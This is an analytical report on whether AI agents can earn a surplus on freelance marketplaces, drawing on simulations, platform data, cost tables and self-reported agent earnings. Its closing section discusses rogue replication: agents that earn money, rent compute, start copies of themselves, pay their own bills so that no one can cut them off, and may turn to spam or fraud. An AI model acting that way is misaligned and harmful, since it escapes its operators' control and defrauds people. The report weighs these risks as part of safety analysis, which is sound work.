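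The changes are modest, and the importance of experience in a prediction does not measure how much a client would pay for it. Siddiq and Zhang also had only one snapshot of the profiles and posted rates, from March 2026, and could not include workers who had closed their accounts. If AI drove certain kinds of workers off the platform, the results would not show it.

The trend might make it easier for an agent with a new account to win work by charging less, but reviews would protect an established account less. In Cui and colleagues' study of bids on Freelancer.com, however, reputation became more closely linked to callbacks after an AI proposal writer was introduced. Both findings could be true if clients trust reviews more than polished proposals but care less than before about a worker's whole profile.

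Human freelancers with strong records have still lost work. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release about a study in *Organization Science*, says that high-earning freelancers had larger drops in jobs and pay than lower performers.

Some clients already use AI's low cost to bargain. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found in the September survey that 28.7% of digital freelancers had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Only 144 digital freelancers took part, so sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way. The figure also counts requests rather than actual rate cuts, and 45% of these freelancers reported having more work than a year earlier, while 15% reported having less.

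### A simulated market where agents undercut each other

No large marketplace yet publishes data on what happens when most bidders are agents, but two research groups have simulated one. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, gave language models the role of freelancers. In each round, an agent either bid on jobs or trained to improve a skill. The platform scored each bid by the agent's reputation and by how far the bid fell below the client's budget:

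score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

It then added randomness to represent clients' individual tastes and assigned each agent up to three jobs per round. Agents received the price they had bid regardless of quality, but bad work hurt their reputation.

Under this rule, an agent that halves its bid raises its score by 32%. A rival that keeps its original price needs a reputation 59% higher to match that score. Undercutting therefore works partly because of the weights the researchers chose. When they raised the weight on price from 0.1 to 0.9, the average bid of their best-performing type of agent fell from 93% of the budget to 62%.

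Eight models competed with two fixed strategies for 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, earned the most, at $727. It won 93% of the time, and its winning bids averaged 55% of the budget. GPT-5 came second with $703, and its winning bids averaged 74% of the budget. A strategy of always bidding 90% of the budget made $375.

The simulation doesn't charge agents for computation, which favours the lowest bidder. GPT-OSS-120B did about 40% more work than GPT-5, measured by the jobs' budgets, and earned only slightly more. If computation had cost more than about 6% of each job's budget, GPT-5 would have made the larger profit. This is a rough calculation from the average bids, but it shows how easily charging for inference could change the ranking.

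Chiu and colleagues then let agents see the winning prices from the previous round. The average winning bid late in the simulation fell from 71% of the budget to 61%, and it fell under every version of the rules they tried. The agents also spent less time training. If the price of a $200 job fell by the same proportion, the agent with Fable 5.2's acceptance rate would keep about $11 instead of $37.

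Real prices could fall further than this. In the simulation, clients don't adjust their budgets in response to low bids and can't do the work themselves. On a real marketplace, clients who kept receiving bids at 60% of their budget would probably post smaller budgets.

An agent prompted to assess its own skills, study its rivals and plan ahead gained about 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts, and more often won jobs without making the lowest bid. This supports the idea that skill in running an agent has value, at least until rivals copy the prompt. Chiu and colleagues also expect reputation to matter less if clients gain a cheap and reliable way to check work, leaving sellers to compete on price alone. Better automatic checking would help an agent avoid delivering bad work, but it would also remove one of the agent's defences against cheaper rivals.

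### Diagon and the price of a task

The second simulation includes computing costs, but it also assumes generous rewards. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) set up a market of 25 agents that used five inexpensive models. Each agent received tasks that it had to hire another agent to do, and it could also bid on other agents' tasks. The 234 tasks were real work, such as data queries and document editing, taken from existing benchmarks.

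Bidders submitted sealed prices and short proposals. The hiring agent chose a bidder, inspected the finished work and paid between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the system removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

The surplus per completed task (the value of the work minus the cost of computation) was 58% higher in the market than in a version where agents did all their own tasks. But hiring agents judged middling work poorly and paid less than the agreed price for 14% of adequate deliverables. Agents that paid others more fully tended to end up richer, though this doesn't show that fair payment caused their success. When the researchers replaced agents much more often, both quality and wealth fell.

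These profits depend on a reward that the researchers set in advance. For each task, they measured what a reference model spent on one attempt and divided that by its success rate to get the model's cost-of-pass. The hiring agent receives five times that amount, which it can share with the agent it hires.

By the same rule, the first scenario in the worked example would bring in five times $312.50 (50/0.16), or $1,562.50, instead of $200. Diagon therefore shows how agents divide a large existing surplus, but not whether they make money at real freelance prices. Liu and colleagues don't report whether bids fell over time, and the reward stays at five times the reference cost however many agents compete.

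Their results do suggest a minimum size for profitable jobs. Agents used tokens to bid, choose a contractor, inspect the work and decide what to pay. A single task was worth too little to cover the cost of those tokens, so the researchers had to bundle ten similar tasks into each contract. Very small jobs between agents may therefore be unprofitable even when the work itself costs almost nothing.

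### Larger budgets but similar hourly rates

Data from real marketplaces are less dramatic than the simulation results. *Work at the Frontier*, a study that OpenAI and Upwork released on 10 November 2026, found larger budgets and longer hours on AI-related projects. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an article on a small Indian news site, reports the main figures. AI-related posts on Upwork had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same type of work and month, but their posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher.

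Hourly contracts for AI-related work also involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. If the same were true of fixed-price projects, most of the extra budget would pay for the extra hours, and pay per hour would be only about 8% higher. This comparison is approximate because the budgets and hours come from different sets of jobs.

The study compares two kinds of job over the same period, so it doesn't show whether prices rose or fell. An agent also couldn't necessarily do the work in an AI-related post. The client might want a person to connect an AI system to a company's software. The figures are associations. Both companies behind the study would benefit from evidence that AI creates well-paid work.

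Some evidence suggests that prices are falling where AI makes production easy. Upwork's *Future Workforce Index* (2026) reports that new contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13%. Total earnings in this category would therefore have risen by about 65%. In professional services where experts use AI, volume grew 72% and earnings rose 22%. Upwork used a language model to classify the jobs, so some of the change could come from how the model sorted them. Contracts may also have become smaller, in which case a 13% fall in earnings per contract wouldn't mean a 13% fall in the price of the same job.

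If the price of the same job fell 13% a year and nothing else changed, the agent with Fable 5.2's acceptance rate would make a profit of about $13 after one year on a job that pays $200 today. Its profit would disappear after roughly 20 months.

### Fewer small jobs

Demand seems to be falling most sharply for the jobs an agent would be most likely to take. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says Upwork's managers acknowledged in the first quarter of 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. It also says Fiverr's active buyers fell 21.9% over the year to the second quarter, while the number of clients completing projects of $1,000 or more rose 13%.

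These figures come from second-hand accounts of what the companies told investors, so the direction of change is more certain than the exact numbers. Upwork (2026) itself described a "rotation toward higher-value, more complex work" in its remarks on the third quarter. CNews' *Генеративный ИИ разорвал фриланс надвое* (2026), a Russian summary of research that draws on company filings, reports a longer decline at Fiverr, from a peak of 4.2 million buyers in 2021 and 2022 to 3.1 million in 2025. Average spending per buyer doubled from $170 in 2019 to $342 in 2025. Some of the lost buyers may have stopped using freelancers after the pandemic, so AI may not explain the whole decline.

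A weak market below $500 would affect most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If their prices follow the log-normal distribution described earlier, about 73% cost less than $500, but these account for only 18% of the total value. An agent limited to small jobs would therefore compete for a shrinking number of contracts in a part of the market that was already small by value.

The loss of small jobs also makes price trends hard to interpret. Suppose a marketplace has 100 jobs at $100 and ten at $1,000, for an average price of $182. If half of the small jobs disappear and the rest fall to $80, the average rises to $233, even though no client is paying more. A similar effect may explain why, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, client budgets for jobs that AI could easily automate rose 5.71% after ChatGPT's release, even as those jobs became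 scarcer and attracted 8.57% more applications each. It may also explain part of the record $5,418 in annual spending per active Upwork client that finanzen.at's *Upwork* (2026) reports.

One figure in Huxiu's article comes closer to a price for comparable work. Vollna, which tracks Upwork posts, found that the typical maximum hourly rate offered for expert-level jobs in writing, design, and sales and marketing fell by about $5 between 2024 and 2025. These are offers rather than payments, and the mix of jobs within each category may have changed.

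Larger jobs would give an agent more room to absorb a fall in prices. On a $1,000 job, an agent with a 41% acceptance rate could spend $150 on each attempt and make about $514 per accepted job, with the other costs as before. If the price fell by half, it would still make about $64. But the same acceptance rate may not hold for the large jobs that clients still post, since many of those clients want experience, judgment and someone to take responsibility for the result.

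## How much surplus could one agent accumulate?

An agent's income depends on how many jobs it wins and how much it keeps from each. With the best acceptance rate so far and the costs from the worked example, one agent doing $200 jobs might accumulate about $300 a month. With cheaper inference, more reliable work and 100 contracts a month, that could rise to about $12,000. Real agents with published earnings have made far less, and the two whose accounts include running costs both lost money.

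### Three monthly budgets

The surplus over a month is:

monthly surplus = accepted jobs × M − fixed costs

Fixed costs are what the agent pays whether or not it has work, mainly for a server. The table assumes $300 a month, or $10 a day, which is what the operator of one real agent estimates its server costs. The values of M come from the worked example and its variants, assuming it costs $5 to win each contract.

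| Scenario | Cost per attempt and acceptance rate | Contracts taken | Accepted jobs | M | Monthly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-making | $50, 16% | 25 | 4 | −$173.75 | −$995 |
| Modest | $50, 41% | 40 | 16.5 | $36.67 | $305 |
| Favourable | $5, 80% | 100 | 80 | $157.50 | $12,300 |

The modest agent has to take about 20 contracts a month to pay for its server. At 40 contracts a month, it needs 15 acceptances to avoid a loss, and it would fall short about one month in four. If each contract cost $17 to win instead of $5, it would lose an average of $175 a month.

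Larger jobs would change the surplus more than a few extra jobs would. If the 40 contracts paid $1,000 each, each attempt cost $150 and clients still accepted 41% of the work, the surplus would be about $8,200.

None of these budgets includes pay for a person to look after the agent. Five hours of an operator's time at $50 an hour would use up most of the modest surplus.

### What the surplus would buy

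The hardware these sums could rent gives a sense of their size. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, puts the median rental price of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, at about $3.39 an hour. At that price, the modest agent's $305 buys 90 hours on one GPU. The favourable agent's $12,300 buys about 3,600 hours, enough to run five GPUs all month.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, the open-weight model priced earlier, needs at least four such GPUs. The modest agent could run it for 22 hours a month with its $305. The favourable agent could run it all month for about $9,900 and have $2,400 left. The same $305 would buy much more work if spent on tokens from a provider, enough for 18 of the earlier 200-step jobs on Fable 5.2 or about 600 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

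The number of hours depends heavily on the supplier. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists July prices from $2.20 to $12.29 an hour, so $12,300 could buy between 1,000 and 5,600 hours. Both price guides come from companies that rent out GPUs.

GPU prices can also rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a fixed surplus bought 28% less GPU time. Capacity without a long contract had sold out, so an agent with money might still have had to wait.

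### What limits the number of jobs

Forty contracts a month is a lot for a freelance account. In the Freelancer.com categories that Cui and colleagues studied, bidders won one contract per 186 bids. At that rate an agent would need to place 7,440 bids a month, and clients posted about 12,700 jobs a month in those categories. The favourable agent would need 18,600 bids, which is more than the number of jobs posted. An established account wins more often than the average bidder, but an agent can't win this many contracts just by sending more proposals.

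Other people's agents make this harder. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that easier applications have already congested the labour market, with many firms reporting several times more applicants than in previous years. If agents had to place twice as many bids to win each contract, even the modest agent would need more bids than there were posts.

New accounts also start without ratings. Chiu and colleagues' simulated market shows how much that could cost. It calculates an agent's reputation as

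reputation = (good + W × base rate) / (good + bad + W)

where "good" and "bad" are running tallies of past performance that give recent jobs more weight, and W is the weight on the base rate that newcomers start with. In one experiment W was 1 and each older result lost 15% of its weight whenever a new one arrived. Suppose the base rate is 0.6, an accepted job counts as fully good and a rejected one as fully bad. A rival with a long perfect record would have a reputation of about 0.95. Under the simulation's scoring rule, a newcomer would have to bid $101 to compete equally with that rival's $200.

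A newcomer that does good work catches up within a few jobs, but the modest agent never would, because its rejections would lower its reputation to about 0.44, below where it started. It would then have to bid $63 to compete with the rival's $200 bid, but it needs $159 to break even. Real rating systems differ, but an agent that disappoints most of its clients is unlikely to keep winning 40 contracts a month.

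A highly rated agent has an advantage because it can do many jobs at once. When Chiu and colleagues let agents take more jobs per round, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone equal) to 1, was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 kinds of skill. One agent could therefore dominate a narrow line of work, but its reputation would help it less in other kinds of work.

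Payment holds limit growth at the start but matter much less once an agent has built up a reserve. Money from Upwork clients can take 19 days to arrive after the agent submits its work. At $55 per contract for inference and bids, the modest agent would have about $1,400 tied up at any time. An agent with only $200 could start just three contracts before having to wait for payment, and there is a 20% chance that clients would reject all three.

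Demand is weakest on the marketplaces that software can join most easily. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* counted 15,155 listings on x402, a payment network for agents, on 21 August 2026. They had about $32,000 of sales in 30 days, 68% of which went to a single gift card service. An agent that captured all the rest would take in around $10,000 a month, less than the $16,000 of accepted work that the favourable scenario needs. The median listing made two cents a month. On another marketplace, OpenTask, 290 agents had offered their services without getting a single contract.

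### When reinvestment stops paying

An agent can reinvest its surplus by starting copies of itself. Each new copy needs about $930 to cover a month's server bill and $630 of inference and bids while it waits for payment. The favourable agent's surplus from one month would pay for 13 copies. If money were the only constraint and every agent did this each month, there would be 14 agents in the second month and 196 in the third.

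Those 196 agents would need 19,600 contracts a month, but in the categories that Cui and colleagues studied, clients awarded only about 3,500 a month to all bidders combined. Earnings compound only while the agent can use extra computation to get more paid work, so growth would stop long before the agent ran out of money to invest.

Copies also lower each other's prices. The next table starts from the favourable scenario and assumes that each additional copy, at 100 contracts a month, lowers the price in its line of work by $30. The $30 is illustrative, because no one has measured the real effect.

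| Copies | Price per job | Surplus per copy | Total surplus | Added by the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $12,300 | $12,300 | $12,300 |
| 2 | $170 | $10,140 | $20,280 | $7,980 |
| 3 | $140 | $7,980 | $23,940 | $3,660 |
| 4 | $110 | $5,820 | $23,280 | −$660 |
| 5 | $80 | $3,660 | $18,300 | −$4,980 |
| 6 | $50 | $1,500 | $9,000 | −$9,300 |
| 7 | $20 | −$660 | −$4,620 | −$13,620 |

An operator who owns all the copies does best with three, because a fourth would make $5,820 but cost the other three more than that. If the copies belong to different owners, or each one pursues its own profit, joining remains profitable for new copies until there are six, and the total surplus is then lower than that of a single agent. Moving into other kinds of work would postpone the limit if the agent is good at them and can build a reputation there.

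Ten copies of the loss-making agent would lose $9,950 a month in total, and they would probably fail at the same kinds of job because they run on the same model.

The agent could instead use more computation on each job to improve its work. Raising the acceptance rate from 80% to 100% is worth $34 per contract, or $3,400 a month, so the favourable agent shouldn't spend more than that on the extra computation.

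### An estimate of $2 million a year

Stakenborg's follow-up to *Agent Economics*, *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, gives a much higher figure. It describes an agent that charges $6,000 each for jobs that would take a human a week, and succeeds at half of them. A second model checks the work and catches 45% of the failures, so 64% of the work delivered is good. With about nine regular clients, the two models make $3,923 per delivery and $237,000 a month, or between $2 million and $3 million a year.

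Dividing one figure by the other gives 60 deliveries a month. Each client would have to order nearly seven weeks' worth of work every month and pay about $40,000 for it. The margin also seems to be based on clients paying for half of the bad work, because it implies average revenue of $4,926 per delivery, or 82% of the price.

At the freelance rate of $22 an hour, the same week of work sells for $880. After a 10% fee, and with the post's cost of $1,003 per delivery, the pair would lose about $350 per delivery. But the post assumes 22 cents per step, while Fable 5.2 costs about 8.4 cents in the earlier calculation. At that cost the pair would make about $265 per delivery, or roughly $16,000 a month if it could find 60 jobs. The estimate is therefore not absurd as a description of what cheap inference allows, but freelance prices would eliminate over nine-tenths of the projected income.

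Starting the business is the harder part in Stakenborg's model. Finding clients and arranging payment counts as a 160-hour plan, which an agent with a 40-hour time horizon completes 16% of the time. Over ten attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 83%. This assumes the attempts are independent, but evidence on retries suggests that an agent that fails at something once is likely to fail at it again. However, the post forecast 40-hour horizons for November 2027, and the best models of November 2026 are estimated at 30 to 40 hours, close to that level a year early.

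### What agents have actually earned

The operator who counted the x402 listings had given an agent a server and 21.5 USDC, worth $21.50, and tasked it with paying for itself. After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC, so the agent had earned $1.11. The server cost about $300 over that month, at the operator's estimate of $10 a day. The operator describes the agent as roughly 125 times short of covering its costs, but $300 is about 270 times $1.11.

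The agent's work was apparently good. It made 50 submissions to bounties, which are open tasks with a prize, and won two of them, one against 128 people. None of its submissions was rejected. Still, it never made a sale, and all of its income came from bounties that people had posted. The account appears in a request for $8,000 of funding, and the operator concedes that one agent run by one person can't show whether agents in general could support themselves.

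The second account, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* by samiopenlife, presents itself as the work of an AI agent with a budget of $30 a day. The agent's only income was $50 from a contract to build a bot in its second week, which left a net loss of about $2,320. One agent marketplace rejected all its bids, a listing on ClawGig brought no jobs, and two publishing platforms closed its accounts. Much of the money went on writing essays and building a website, so a more focused agent would have spent less.

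*I gave my AI agent $50* describes a more positive case but leaves out the inference bill. The agent made about $25 in five days by selling collections of prompts. Many of the downloads followed a post by its human operator that attracted over 200,000 views, so the result depended on free advertising. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn claim, also without costs, that another agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or about ten cents a post.

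These accounts are all self-reported, and people may be more likely to write about amusing failures than about profits, partly because a firm that makes money with an agent has little reason to tell its competitors. Still, they are the only direct evidence, and they show a lack of buyers at least as clearly as a lack of ability in the agents.

### Who owns the money

Freelance platforms contract with identified people or firms, so the surplus normally belongs to whoever operates the agent. The operator also bears the losses, owes the tax and is responsible for the work. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a new payment infrastructure for agents, accepts that today's agents cannot own assets or enter binding agreements. Shahidi and colleagues define agents as software that acts for a principal, the person or business that deploys it.

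Software can control a wallet without legally owning it. The $22.61 in the August experiment belonged to the operator, who had provided the first $21.50. Qu and colleagues note that courts and regulators hold developers, deployers or operators responsible for what AI software does, because the law does not treat the software as a legal actor.

Qu and colleagues also consider whether the law should give such agents a limited legal identity, as it does companies, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. People could then use an agent to shield themselves from liability, so Qu and colleagues suggest making the agent's funds open to freezing or seizure while still holding liable those who materially enable its deployment or benefit from it.

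Ordinarily, the $12,300 a month in the favourable case is business income. The agent can spend it on more computation only if the operator allows this or fails to notice.

### Does the income matter for safety?

METR's 2024 work on rogue replication raised this concern early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on it, says the components of autonomous replication include earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing copies and adapting to countermeasures. An AI system that could do all of these would no longer depend on a person to keep it running. The survey adds that copies that earn more efficiently would displace the others, so the population would get better at earning over time. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* similarly argues that agents that earn more than they spend would survive, then replicate, then evolve,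 though it describes its scenarios as illustrative.

The argument is weakest where it moves from survival to replication. The calculations above suggest that an agent can cover its costs and still have no profitable use for another copy. A commenter in *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online discussion, also argues that the best models are expensive to run and that large numbers of them might not find enough paid work. Rogue agents would also have to compete with legitimate firms that use the same models and have more money, better reputations and no need to hide.

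RepliBench, a self-replication test from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four capabilities, one of which is obtaining money or computation. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But AISI found the improvement only in controlled, simplified environments. It considered real-world success unlikely at the time, partly because models struggled to obtain computing resources and keep access to them. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The published results are from the third quarter of 2025, so newer models may do better.

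Stakenborg's follow-up concludes that a self-funding pair of agents would be "an economic nuisance, not an existential threat" as long as models remain unreliable over long plans. It adds that a pair with money can buy access to each better model as it comes out, which makes this conclusion less certain. Qu and colleagues argue that even a few self-funding agents could matter, as early malware and botnets did.

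Much of this disagreement is about how much money an agent would need. A misaligned AI that needed large amounts of computation would get little from freelance work, since even the favourable agent could rent only five GPUs. An agent that only had to keep running would need far less. With $305 a month, the modest agent could pay its own bills, so no one could control it by refusing to pay them, although the model provider could still close its account.

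Such an agent could also earn more than freelance work pays. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They expect alignment training to reduce that risk but not remove it. A low margin on freelance jobs would therefore offer limited reassurance, because it could make illegal alternatives more attractive.
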